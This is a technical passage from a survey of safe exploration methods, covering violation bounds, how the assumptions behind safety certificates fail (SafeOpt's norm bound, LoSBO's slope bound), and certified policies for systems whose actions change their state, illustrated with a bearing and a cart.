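The impossibility depends on requiring safety in every round. If only the total violation matters, the learner can skip the conversion and play the online learner's proposals directly from the possible set O_t. Lemma 4.4 of the preprint, which is Lemma 4.5 in the 2025 version, states that with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

Regret_T ≤ Reg_OL and Σ f*(a_t) ≤ αT + 20·Reg·E(F0, α)/α for every α > 0.

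V_κ does not appear in either bound. The second bound is the earlier one on the summed widths, which limit the total violation of a learner that plays from the possible set.

Reg_OL bounds the expected loss of the proposals, so the lemma's bound on actual regret needs the same allowance for random draws as the main theorem, √(2T ln(1/δ)), and a third δ. The proof gives a stronger bound on violations than the lemma states. Because widths are never negative, it also bounds the sum of max(f*(a_t), 0), in which safe rounds cannot cancel unsafe ones.

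In the three-action example, a learner that must stay safe can never tell f* from f′. Suppose instead that the learner is allowed to violate the constraint, and that f′ is true. It plays action 3, where the two functions differ by 0.5. If Reg is 1 and the predictions are exact, five rounds are enough to rule out f*, and action 3 leaves the possible set. The total violation is 5 · 0.4 = 2. If f* is true, action 3 is safe and there is no violation.

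On the small machine, the same method overloads the bearing every day, although the average violation goes to zero. Suppose the loss at speed a is again 1 − a/3, Reg is 4, and the predictions match the true θ. The operator then runs at the fastest speed still possible, which is always above 2. On the first day this is speed 3, with a load of 1.5 times the limit. The overload falls to about 2% after 10,000 days and 0.2% after a million. The total violation over a million days is about 4,000, compared with a guaranteed maximum of about 67,000.

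The violations are also unnecessary in this case, because the scaling method of Hutchinson and colleagues keeps regret low without them. The relaxation makes a large difference only when the certified set is stuck or grows very slowly.

### Exploring without a safe start

Lemma 4.4 hardly depends on the initial safe set, which only narrows the class F at the start. Even a learner that knows no safe action can play from the possible set. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) study such a learner in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*. In reinforcement learning, each action also influences the situation, or state, in which the learner chooses next. The learner plays K episodes of H steps each. Every state has at least one safe action, but the learner doesn't know which.

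Since violations are then unavoidable, Wei and colleagues count them without cancellation. At each step, their algorithm picks the action with the highest value of

estimated future reward − Z · max(estimated constraint value, 0).

Both estimates are optimistic, so the reward estimate is likely to be too high and the constraint estimate too low. The learner therefore tries actions whose safety is uncertain. The weight Z increases with every violation and is at least k in episode k, so an action that looks unsafe even under the optimistic constraint estimate becomes less and less attractive.

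Wei and colleagues bound the total violation by the summed errors of the constraint estimates plus 2H² log K. The summed errors play the same role as the summed widths in Lemma 4.4. The second term arises because the algorithm only penalizes actions that look unsafe, whereas Sridharan and Yoo's learner never plays an action outside the possible set. In Wei and colleagues' simulation, which has 1,000 episodes of 15 steps, this term is about 3,100, which is large compared with the run's 15,000 steps. The term grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, so it matters less in longer runs.

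For linear constraints with d parameters, the total violation is of order H√(dK), up to logarithmic factors, and the regret is of order √(d³H⁴K). Wei and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any learner in this setting has an expected violation of at least order √(HK). Some growth in the total violation is therefore unavoidable without a known safe action.

In the simulation, the learner had to cross a 10-by-10 grid with hazards to reach a goal, and its moves went in the intended direction 90% of the time. The learner earned about as much reward as a method that ignored the constraint, and violated the constraint far less. A third method, which let safe steps offset unsafe ones when adjusting its penalty, also had less violation than the method that ignored the constraint, but it made little progress towards the goal.

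It is less clear how much a known safe action would help in this setting. In 2021, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang assumed one in every state, aiming to avoid violations altogether. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) reports that their proof of sublinear regret is incorrect. Wei and colleagues list the same order of regret for that earlier method as for their own, which would mean, if the proof were correct, that avoiding violations did not worsen the rate.

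### Constraints that arrive after the action

Violations can also be unavoidable for a reason unrelated to exploration. In *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sinha and Vaze (2024) let an adversary choose a new convex constraint in every round and reveal the whole constraint function only after the learner has acted. They assume only that some action satisfies the constraints of all rounds. The learner does not need to experiment, because it sees each constraint in full, but no certificate from earlier rounds can cover a constraint that the adversary has yet to choose.

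Their learner keeps a running total Q of its violations, again without cancellation. In each round it takes one gradient step on the loss plus the current violation, with a weight on the violation that grows exponentially with Q. After rescaling the losses and constraints, they show that in every round t,

e^{λQ} − 1 + Regret_t ≤ λ√t · e^{λQ} + √t, with λ = 1/(2√T).

Since λ√t is at most 1/2, moving the first term on the right to the left gives

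½e^{λQ} + Regret_t ≤ √t + 1.

The exponential in this inequality is positive, so the regret is at most √t + 1. The regret is also at least −t/2, because the rescaled losses of two actions differ by at most 1/2. The exponential is therefore at most of order t, and Q is at most of order √T log T.

In the original units, let D be the diameter of the action set and G the bound on the slopes of the losses and constraints. The regret is at most 2GD(√T + 1), and the total violation is at most 4GD√T · ln(2 + 4T). With GD = 1 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 2,000 and 61,000. Sinha and Vaze also prove a lower bound that matches their result up to a logarithmic factor.

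## What the certificate assumes, and how it fails

Certified actions are safe because f* belongs to the plausible set in every round. In the method of Sridharan and Yoo, four conditions together ensure this:

1. Every action in A0 is safe. The learner discards all functions that make one of these actions unsafe, so a mistake in A0 removes f* before the first round.
2. The function f* is in F and stays the same in every round. A bearing that wears out breaks this condition, even if F describes a new bearing perfectly.
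3. The error bound holds, so the oracle's predictions differ from the true values by at most Reg in total squared error.
4. The noise averages zero in every round, and large values are about as rare as under a bell curve. The error bound in turn relies on this.

The risk δ covers only unlucky noise. If an operator sets δ to 1% but believes the function class has a 90% chance of being right, the 99% guarantee holds only if the class is right.

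### Three ways to lose the true function

On the small machine, the load is θ times the speed, the true θ is 0.5, and the bearing can take speeds up to 2. Suppose the operator wrongly believes that all speeds up to 2.2 are safe. Running at 2.2 overloads the bearing by 10%. The belief also rules out every value of θ above 0.455, including the true one. If Reg is 4, the machine runs at speed 1 and the predictions match θ = 0.5, some wrong values stay plausible for 1,936 days. The plausible set is then empty, which reveals a mistake, but the usual fallback is A0, the operator's mistaken set of safe speeds. If the oracle predicts only with the remaining functions, the plausible set may never become empty, because the predictions stay close to one of those functions.

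An error bound that is too small does similar damage. Suppose the oracle predicts with θ = 0.44 for 400 days at speed 1, so its total squared error is 1.44. With Reg = 4, the plausible factors run from 0.34 to 0.54, and the operator certifies speeds up to 1.85. With Reg = 1, they run from 0.39 to 0.49, which excludes the true factor, and the operator certifies speeds up to 2.04, slightly above the limit. Better predictions later cannot make the true factor plausible again, because its total squared error never falls. They can eventually empty the plausible set, but here that takes another 910 days of perfect predictions.

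Noise that does not average to zero may be undetectable from the readings. If the sensor understates every load by a fifth, the readings fit θ = 0.4 at every speed, so none of them contradicts the class. The certified set then grows towards speed 2.5, where the true load is 25% over the limit. Noise with frequent extreme values is easier to detect, but it can push the oracle's error above Reg more often than δ allows.

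### A straight line through a curved load

The second condition can fail while everything the learner measures looks right. Suppose the dial runs from 0 to 6 and the load grows with the square of the speed, so that

f*(a) = a²/4 − 1,

and speeds up to 2 are safe. The operator still fits θa − 1, with θ between 0 and 1. At speed 1 the true value is −0.75, which the operator explains with θ = 0.25. Under that factor the load reaches the limit at speed 4, where the true load is four times what the bearing can take.

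With Reg = 4 and exact predictions, the factors that remain plausible after n days at speed 1 lie within 2/√n of 0.25.

| Days at speed 1 | Plausible θ | Certified up to | True load there, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 to 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 2.86 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 3.70 | 3.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.248 to 0.252 | 3.97 | 3.94 |

The certificates are correct for the first 64 days, but only because the operator is still very uncertain about θ. After that, the operator certifies more unsafe speeds with every further day at speed 1. The width shrinks towards zero at all speeds, even though every plausible function ends up wrong by about 3 at speed 4. The other three conditions hold, including the error bound, because the predictions at speed 1 are accurate.

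Readings at a second speed would expose the mistake. At speed 2 the true value is 0, which requires θ = 0.5. After 400 days at speed 1 and 20 at speed 2, no single value of θ fits both, provided the oracle predicts both values correctly. To do so, it must be free to predict values outside the linear class. But after 400 days at speed 1 the certified set already extends to 2.86, and the method does not require the operator to stop at 2 on the way.

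### Allowing for a class that is wrong by a known amount

Suppose the operator knows that some function g in F is within ν of f* at every action. The learner can then protect g instead of f* and add a margin to cover the difference.

1. On A0, f* is at most 0, so g is at most ν. The learner therefore starts with all functions that are at most ν on A0.
2. By the triangle inequality, the distance from g to the predictions is at most the distance from g to f* plus the distance from f* to the predictions:

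 √(Σ_{s<t} (g(a_s) − ẑ_s)²) ≤ ν√(t−1) + √Reg.

The learner keeps every function f that satisfies this inequality when substituted for g. It certifies an action a outside A0 only if f(a) ≤ −ν for every function it has kept. Since g is one of them, f*(a) ≤ g(a) + ν ≤ 0.

The second step still assumes that the predictions match f* to within Reg. A guarantee that only compares the oracle with functions in F does not ensure this. The oracle's total squared error may grow by order ν² per round, and Reg has to grow with it.

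The repair permanently limits the certified set, because the uncertainty about θ after n days at speed 1 is 2/√n + ν, which never falls below ν. If the small machine's load really is 0.5a, but the operator allows for ν = 0.05, the certified set grows towards speed 0.95/0.55 = 1.73 instead of 2.

For the curved load, the repair helps only on a short dial. If the dial ends at 2.5, the best straight line is off by at most 0.27, and readings at speed 1 eventually certify speeds up to about 1.4. If the dial ends at 3, the best line is off by up to 0.39, and the same readings certify speeds only up to 0.97, which is less than the operator knew to be safe at the start. The operator also has to get ν from another source, because they cannot tell from readings at speed 1 how far the load bends at higher speeds.

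### The multiplier that common implementations leave out

SafeOpt's safety guarantee depends on β, the number of standard deviations by which its confidence intervals extend to either side of the estimate. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, compared the values that the theory requires with those that people use. A valid choice is

β_t = B + (R/s)·√(ln det(I + K_t/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

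where B bounds the norm of f*, R describes the size of the noise, s² is the noise variance in the model, and K_t contains the covariances among the past actions.

Implementations usually fix β at a small number. The quadrotor experiments used 2, GoSafe used 3, and a later extension of GoSafe used 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that had used a valid bound. If the norm of f* is 10, this formula gives a valid β above 10 in every round, so the usual value of 2 is less than a fifth of the valid one.

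To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions of norm 10 and, for each function, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings. With β = 2, the true function left its interval at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failures must have been concentrated in some of the functions.

An interval can fail at an action the learner never plays, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They ran each version 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 rounds per run. The safety threshold was slightly below each function's average performance, and the first safe action lay in the same safe interval as the best one. In the table, performance is how far the recommended action exceeds the threshold, as a share of what the best action achieves.

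| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
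| Slope bound only (LoSBO) | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

SafeOpt's guarantee limits the risk to at most δ for every function whose norm is within the bound, so the worst function is the right test. In the paper's experiments with β = 2, the worst function produced 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000, about seven times the average. With a norm bound of 2.5, the average was 0.859%, below the study's δ of 1%, but one function produced violations in 1,338 of 10,000 runs, when the guarantee allows 100.

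A further test gave the learner a kernel that was too smooth, with a length scale four times the true one. As with the straight line, the learner assumed the wrong class of functions, and it again violated the constraint. The reported violation rates are inconsistent, because the rate for the worst function (943 of 10,000 runs, or 9.43%) cannot be lower than the rate across all runs (12.57%).

### Why nobody can look up the norm

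An operator may know from experience how fast a load can rise, but is unlikely to know the load function's norm in the kernel's function space. For many common kernels, this norm is a kind of energy that weights rapid oscillations heavily. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed its several equivalent mathematical descriptions and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound B on the norm, except in trivial cases.

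Measurements do not determine the norm either. Methods that compute it from values at finitely many points generally give lower bounds, because the function may vary irregularly between the points. Most other uses of kernels, such as proofs of how quickly a method learns, require only that the norm be finite. SafeOpt needs the actual number before the first round, because trying several values on the real machine may break the machine.

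Choosing a very large B is safe but often useless. In the table, doubling the correct bound raised the share of runs that never started exploring from 30% to 68%. It is also hard to know what counts as very large. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), which summarizes this work, concludes that algorithms of this type cannot currently ensure safety in practice while they rely on a norm bound.

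### Certifying with a slope bound alone

LoSBO, the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, takes the norm out of the safety rule. It needs a bound L on the slope of f* and a bound E on the size of the noise in any single reading. After a reading z at action a, it certifies every action a′ with

z + E + L|a − a′| ≤ 0.

The proof takes one line. Since z = f*(a) + ξ and ξ is at least −E, f*(a) is at most z + E, so f*(a′) ≤ f*(a) + L|a − a′| ≤ z + E + L|a − a′| ≤ 0. The guarantee has no δ because the argument involves no probability. The Gaussian process still helps to choose among certified actions, but a wrong kernel or a small β can now only slow the learner down. In the study, LoSBO with β = 2 outperformed SafeOpt run with the correct norm bound.

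The rule uses one reading at a time, so averaging does not help. Suppose f*(1) = −0.5, L = 1 and E = 0.1. A reading of −0.5 certifies speeds up to 1.4. The lowest possible reading, −0.6, certifies speeds up to 1.5, the same limit that exact knowledge of f*(1) would give.

In the experiments, E was twice the largest possible noise. Every newly certified action is then safe by at least the largest noise value, so its readings never show a violation and cause no false alarms. But the safe set also stops expanding at that distance from the limit, however many readings the learner takes.

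LoSBO replaces the norm bound with a bound E on the noise and a bound on the function's slope. An engineer can interpret both assumptions, but either may still be false. Bell-curve noise has no upper bound, so if the operator sets E to three standard deviations, on average between one and two readings in a thousand will be too low by more than E, and each of them could certify an unsafe action. In the experiments, the researchers computed the slope bound from the true function and added 10%, which an operator could not do because the function is unknown. SafeOpt's proof that the certified set keeps growing does not apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, though they did not encounter one.

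The same rule works without a grid of actions. The certified set is a union of balls around past actions. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball separately, which let the team test it with up to ten parameters. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to cars.

### A cheaper estimator with a valid bound

One can also keep the statistical estimate and replace only the norm bound. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, estimate the constraint at an action by a weighted average of the readings within a distance λ of it. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, assumes a known slope bound L, but unlike LoSBO it allows unbounded noise with bell-curve-like tails. For an action whose nearby readings have a total weight κ above 1, the estimate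 of a single constraint is within

Lλ + 2σ·√(ln(D√(1 + κ)/δ)/κ)

of the true value, where σ describes the noise and D is the number of available actions. The bound holds for all actions and rounds simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first term covers differences between the action and its neighbours, and the second covers noise. With L = 1, λ = 0.05, σ = 0.1, 300 actions, δ = 0.01 and a total weight of 400, the margin is about 0.086. More readings can reduce it to 0.05. To reduce it further, the learner must narrow the neighbourhood and average fewer readings.

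In a simulation of a robot arm with seven joints, CoLSafe's certified set stopped growing by the 60th round. SafeOpt needed far more rounds but ended with a larger set. Choosing the last action took SafeOpt about an hour on a laptop and CoLSafe 12.3 seconds. On the real arm, CoLSafe improved performance faster than SafeOpt and caused no failures. The bound holds only if L is valid, and the method takes L as given.

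*Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) instead assumes more about the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve exactly, the error bound is tighter and the learner can certify larger safe regions.

### Learning the missing number from other functions

A norm that nobody can derive might still be estimated from data. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm while the learner explores, so the user does not need to provide a bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also estimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, whereas the earlier work had guarantees only for the norm estimate. It argues that the slope and noise bounds LoSBO needs are also unknown, and that a slope bound is about as hard to estimate as a norm. Fiedler and colleagues had already rejected estimated slope bounds for strict safety, because the readings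 needed for the estimate must themselves be safe.

These estimates replace knowledge about one function with an assumption about a population of functions. Suppose an operator has measured the steepest slope on 50 similar machines and uses the largest value as L for a new one. If all 51 machines are random draws from the same population, the chance that the new machine has the steepest slope is 1 in 51, or about 2%. This guarantee is an average over new machines, and the bound is wrong for any particular machine whose steepest slope exceeds L. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* that the existing statistical guarantees for estimated norms and slopes are of this average kind.

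Related tasks can also shape the kernel. Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023) consider learners that supplement measurements on a real system with quick evaluations of a simplified physical model. During the run, the learner estimates extra parameters that describe how similar the model is to the system. The certificate depends on this similarity estimate, as it did for the mobile phone antennas.

Tokmak and colleagues make the population assumption explicit and drop the norm and the slope bound. They assume that the unknown function is a random draw from a distribution the user can simulate, and that the noise can be simulated too. In each round, their algorithm draws many random functions, adjusts each to fit the readings after subtracting simulated noise, and takes the highest and lowest values at each action as bounds. The functions may have jumps, which a slope bound rules out.

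The number of functions to simulate depends on the required confidence. In an example with 1,000 actions, the bounds had to contain the unknown function with probability 90%, and the simulation could produce bounds that missed this target with probability at most 0.1%. A standard formula required 21,338 functions, of which only 41 determined the bounds. A refined method that counts such functions after each simulation needed 674 simulated functions in its final round and 1,877 overall.

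The algorithm tuned a real Furuta pendulum in 20 rounds without a violation, but its guarantee applies to each round separately. If each round had an independent 10% risk of a violation, the chance of completing 20 rounds without one would be only 12%. The guarantee also assumes that the true function behaves like one of the adjusted functions, although these generally do not follow the distribution that Bayes' rule would give after the readings. If the operator with the curved load simulated only straight lines, this method too would certify speeds close to 4. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

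### A larger class makes a smaller certified set

The curved load also makes it possible to calculate what a more trustworthy class costs. Suppose the operator allows for higher powers of the speed,

f(a) = θ₁a + θ₂a² + … + θ_k a^k − 1,

with no negative coefficients, and knows the value at speed 1 exactly. The coefficients then add up to 0.25. Above speed 1, the worst plausible function puts all of this weight on the highest power, so the operator can certify speeds up to the point where 0.25a^k = 1.

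| Highest power k | Certified up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.15 |

The class with k = 1 is the straight line that led to the overload. The other classes all contain the true load, so their certificates are correct. The class with k = 2 reaches the true limit immediately only because the true load happens to be its worst case. As k grows, the reading at speed 1 certifies a smaller range of speeds above 1.

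Further readings recover much of the difference. With k = 3, an exact reading at speed 1.59 extends the certified set to about 1.94. A larger class therefore takes the operator more time and, if the readings are noisy, leaves some safe speeds near the limit uncertified. If the class is too small, the certificate can allow an unsafe speed that ruins the bearing. The operator cannot tell from the readings at 1 and 1.59 which k is large enough, because every larger k allows other functions that fit both values equally well. The operator has to choose k from knowledge of the machine.

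## Safe sets when an action changes what comes next

In most of the problems so far, the operator could set the dial to any speed each morning, regardless of the previous day's setting. With a robot or vehicle, each action changes the system's state, such as its position and speed, and that state limits what the next action can achieve. An action may therefore satisfy the constraint now but make a violation unavoidable a few steps later.

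### A cart that can no longer stop

Consider a cart on a straight track. Its equations come from a test system that Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, use. The position p must stay between −20 and 20 and the speed v between −15 and 15, both in whole numbers. In each step, the controller changes the speed by some u from −2 to 2:

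p_next = p + v, v_next = v + u.

Suppose the cart is at position 15 with speed 5, which is within both limits. Its next position is 20 whatever the controller does. Full braking reduces the speed to 3, so the step after that takes the cart to 23, off the track.

A learner that only checks whether the next state is within the limits would let this happen. At position 10 and speed 5, it would allow the cart to keep its speed, because position 15 is on the track. Full braking at position 10 would have stopped the cart at 19.

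| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Last position from which the cart can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 5 | 9 | 11 |
| 8 | 20 | 0 |
| 11 | 36 | −16 |
| 12 | 42 | none |

### The largest set in which the cart can stay forever

A set of states is control invariant if every state in it satisfies the constraint and has at least one action that leads to a state in the set. A controller that starts inside the set can therefore stay inside forever. Any union of control invariant sets is also control invariant, so there is a largest one, called the maximal control invariant set. It contains exactly the states from which a controller can satisfy the constraint forever.

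With known dynamics and finitely many states, one can find this set by elimination. The procedure starts with all states that satisfy the constraint, removes those from which every action leads outside the remaining set, and repeats the removal until nothing changes. For the cart, this leaves 621 of the 1,271 states within the limits. None of them has a speed above 11, because the track is too short to stop from such a speed.

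The maximal control invariant set depends only on the true dynamics and the constraint, whereas a non-enlargeable safe set also depends on what the learner considers possible. Suppose the operator cannot rule out that the brakes fail completely above speed 4, although they always work. The operator learns nothing about the brakes at higher speeds by driving at speeds up to 4, and so never certifies speed 5, even in the middle of an empty track. The maximal control invariant set, however, includes speeds up to 11.

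Two learners in separate stuck sets can sometimes certify new actions by pooling their data. In contrast, combining control invariant sets never adds a state outside the maximal one, because the maximal set is already defined with full knowledge of the dynamics.

### Certifying a policy

Safety now depends on a whole sequence of actions, so the learner certifies policies instead of single actions. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the assignment may change from step to step. The learner keeps a set of plausible models of the dynamics instead of a set of plausible constraint functions, and it certifies a policy if the policy is safe under every model in the set.

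Each plausible model may have a safe policy even when no single policy is safe under all of them. Suppose the cart is at position 11 with speed 5, and the operator does not know which way to push the lever to brake. Under each model, some policy stops the cart exactly at 20, but no policy is safe under both. A wrong guess raises the speed to 7, and the cart passes 16 and reaches 23 before braking can help.

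### Certified, true and possible policies

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, build a full method on this definition. The system follows

s_{k+1} = m*(s_k, a_k) + ξ_k,

where m* is the unknown dynamics and the noise ξ_k never exceeds a known bound w. The limits on states and actions are known. The learner never gets to reset the system, so it has to learn from one continuous run.

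A Gaussian process supplies the set M_n of plausible models after n updates. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains m* after every update, provided the learner knows a bound on the norm of m*. Fiedler and colleagues found that nobody can derive this kind of bound in practice.

The counterpart of the initial safe set A0 is a set S_n of states in which a known policy can keep the system under every plausible model. For the cart, this might be a set of states near rest. The learner plans H steps ahead and compares three sets of policies:

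- The certified set P_n contains the policies that respect all limits for H steps and end in S_n, under every model in M_n and every possible noise.
- The true set T_ε contains those that do so under m* and keep a distance of at least ε from every limit, including the edge of S_n.
- The possible set O_{n,ε} contains those that do so with margin ε under at least one model in M_n.

For ε = 0, the certified set lies inside the true set, which lies inside the possible set. The proof is the same as for single actions and uses only the fact that m* is in M_n. Requiring the plan to end in S_n solves the problem with the cart, because after H steps the system is in a state from which the known policy can keep it safe. A finite plan therefore guarantees safety forever.

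### Learning from a path one cannot steer exactly

In the earlier methods, the learner chose exactly where to take its next reading. When the dynamics are unknown, it can't do this, because it doesn't know where its actions will take the system. Prajapat and colleagues therefore let the learner pick a certified policy that passes through an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. If the system follows the predicted path, the learner gets a reading near that state. If the system strays far from the path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the readings there are informative.

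For each state variable, the model gives a range of possible next values. Let the width Δ_n(s, a) be the size of the largest of these ranges when action a is taken in state s. The plan must reach a point where the width is at least ε_d, and a reading counts as informative if the width where it is taken is at least ε_c. Let L bound how much the true system magnifies a gap between two states in one step, and let L_Δ bound how fast the width changes from state to state. Suppose the actual path contained no informative reading.

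1. In one step, the gap between the predicted and the actual path grows by at most a factor of L, plus the noise, plus the width at the predicted state. That width is less than ε_c + L_Δ times the gap.
2. Over a plan of H_c steps, the gap therefore stays below K(ε_c + w), where K is the sum of (L + L_Δ)^k for k from 0 to H_c − 1.
3. When the predicted path reaches width ε_d, the width at the actual state is at least ε_d − L_Δ·K(ε_c + w).

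With ε_d = ε_c + L_Δ·K(ε_c + w), the last expression equals ε_c, which contradicts the assumption. Every plan therefore yields at least one informative reading. As in SafeOpt, the total information is limited, so exploration ends after finitely many plans. The bound on the number of plans has the same form as SafeOpt's, with ε_c in place of ε and without the factor for the number of reachable actions.

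### Covering every connected policy

When exploration ends, the learner has certified every policy in T_ε that a continuous path within T_ε connects to the certified set. It may first need a few extra steps to move the system to the policy's starting state, and these steps are part of the longer horizon H_c. The proof assumes that one such policy is not certified and derives a contradiction:

1. Follow the path from this policy to the certified set. Just outside the certified set there must be a policy π that is almost identical to a certified one.
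2. Exploration has ended, so the width is below ε_d along every predicted path of a certified policy. Widths along the paths of π are nearly as small. All plausible models therefore predict paths for π that stay within ε/2 of each other.
3. Under the true dynamics, π keeps at least ε/2 away from every limit, even after allowing for noise on the way to its starting state. Every other plausible model then keeps π within the limits too, so π is certified after all.

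Step 1 fails if no path of safe policies exists. Suppose a ramp leads over a ditch. A cart is safe if it stops before the ramp or takes the ramp at speed 8 or more, but at any speed in between it lands in the ditch. A gradual change from the stopping policy to the jumping policy passes through policies that end in the ditch. The learner must not try those, and with a flexible model class, it cannot learn enough about the jump from driving slowly.

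For some model classes, a learner can discover such disconnected policies, although Prajapat and colleagues write that one cannot hope to. Their certified set contains every policy that is safe under all plausible models, connected or not. If the class were rigid enough for slow driving to determine the dynamics at speed 8, the learner could certify the jump in advance, as in the earlier example with a cubic constraint. Their theorem does not guarantee discovery in such cases.

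A smaller margin ε can also connect policies that a larger one separates, just as the operator could cross the resonance only when ε was small enough.

The learner cannot choose ε freely, because the smallest allowed value is proportional to the noise bound w and grows rapidly with the horizon. If L = 1, L_Δ = 0.1, H_c = 31 and w = ε_c = 0.001, and each policy's action changes by no more than the state does, then K is about 182, ε_d is about 0.037, and the paper's formulas require ε to be at least 28. The paper's simulated pendulum has the same horizon and noise bound, and its angle may vary by only 3.3 radians. No policy could keep the margin required at this ε, so the coverage guarantee would be empty. Both w and ε_c would have to be about 10⁻⁶ to bring ε below 0.03. The learner remains safe at any ε because it runs only certified policies.

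### Learning only what the task needs

Most tasks do not require the learner to certify every connected policy. In the second algorithm, SageDynX, the learner compares the highest reward that any policy could earn under any plausible model with the reward that the best certified policy is sure to earn. When the two are close enough, the learner stops exploring. Otherwise it looks for an informative path and replans as soon as it gets an informative reading. It always keeps a certified way back to S_n but does not have to return there each time.

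The resulting policy earns within a constant times ε of the best connected policy over H steps. This result also assumes the learner already knows the dynamics inside S_n to within ε_c. For a common smooth kernel and n state variables, the number of samples is of order (1/ε²)·log(1/ε)^{2n}. Prajapat and colleagues prove that every method needs at least order (1/ε²)·log(1/ε)^{n/2} samples. With n = 4 and ε = 0.01, the two logarithmic factors are about 200,000 and 21, so there may be much room for improvement.

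In simulation, a drone had to trace a heart shape and a car had to follow a race track. The comparison methods either did not learn or explored first, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car. SageDynX's regret, measured by how far the vehicle was from where a controller that knew the dynamics would have put it, was about a tenth of theirs. Neither vehicle violated a constraint in its ten runs. Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, roughly half of one time step.

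The program in these experiments lacks the safety guarantee of the theorems. Nobody can check a policy against infinitely many plausible models, so the program draws a few models from the learned distribution and looks for one sequence of actions that is safe under all of them. It used 50 models for the pendulum and 15 for the drone and the car. According to earlier work by the same group, a finite number is enough if one tightens the constraints by an amount that depends on this number, but the experiments leave out the tightening. At any given state, there is a 71% chance that none of 15 draws is more than two standard deviations off in the dangerous direction. Ten runs without a violation are also weak evidence of safety, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a risk of up to 26% per run.

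### Safety on average over an episode

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the sampling part of the theory. The learner works in episodes of T steps and starts afresh after each one. In every episode, the expected total cost must be at most d. This is weaker than requiring safety at every step. For example, if a crash costs 10 and d is 1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten is acceptable.

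Before the first episode, the learner draws N models from a Gaussian process. If N is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ one of them is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. After each episode, the learner clips all N models to the current confidence intervals. Since the true dynamics lie inside these intervals, clipping never moves a model further from them. The learner then runs only policies whose expected cost is at most d − Δ_ζ under all N models, where

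Δ_ζ = ζ·√n·T²·C/σ.

Here n is the number of state variables, C is the highest cost per step, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The margin Δ_ζ covers the difference between the true dynamics and the closest model. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost then stays within d in every episode. Because the noise is Gaussian, the margin grows only with the square of the horizon, whereas the tolerance of Prajapat and colleagues can grow exponentially.

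The numbers are still far from practical. With T = 100, n = 4, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires ζ = 0.000005. The required number of models is at least

log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where B bounds the norm of the difference between the true dynamics and the learner's initial estimate, and φ(ζ) increases as ζ gets smaller. Even if φ were zero, four state variables and δ = 0.01 would require about 13,700 models for B = 2 and 360 trillion for B = 4. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but their theorem does not cover those smaller numbers.

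The policy must also explore, which means that the total uncertainty it is expected to encounter during an episode must reach a threshold. If the policy with the highest expected reward meets this requirement, the learner runs it. If no certified policy meets it, learning ends, and the final policy is within ε of the best one in a connected set like that of Prajapat and colleagues.

Vignola and colleagues describe two related methods that handle exploration differently. ActSafe, by As and colleagues (2025), explores for a fixed number of episodes before maximizing reward. Its theory requires safety under the worst plausible model, but the practical version replaces the search for that model with a heuristic and so loses the guarantee. *Safe exploration via policy priors*, by Wendl and colleagues (2026), adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward and a penalty for uncertainty to the cost.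 The bonus needs careful tuning, since too large a bonus causes needless exploration and too small a bonus causes too little.

In simulations with Gaussian processes, the learner had to swing up a pendulum and balance a pole on a cart. Across five runs, the sampling method met the cost limit in every episode of both tasks. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both. On the pendulum, the sampling method also found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of exploration.

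A test on a remote-controlled race car departed further from the theory by replacing the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, trained on recorded drives before the car began to learn online. The car had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. It improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit in all three runs, while a version that used only the ensemble's average estimate incurred higher costs. The safety theorem does not apply to neural networks, because nothing ensures that any network in the ensemble is close to the true dynamics. If the recorded drives contain no skid, for example, all the networks may be wrong about skidding in the same way.

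### When the zone and the model stop improving together

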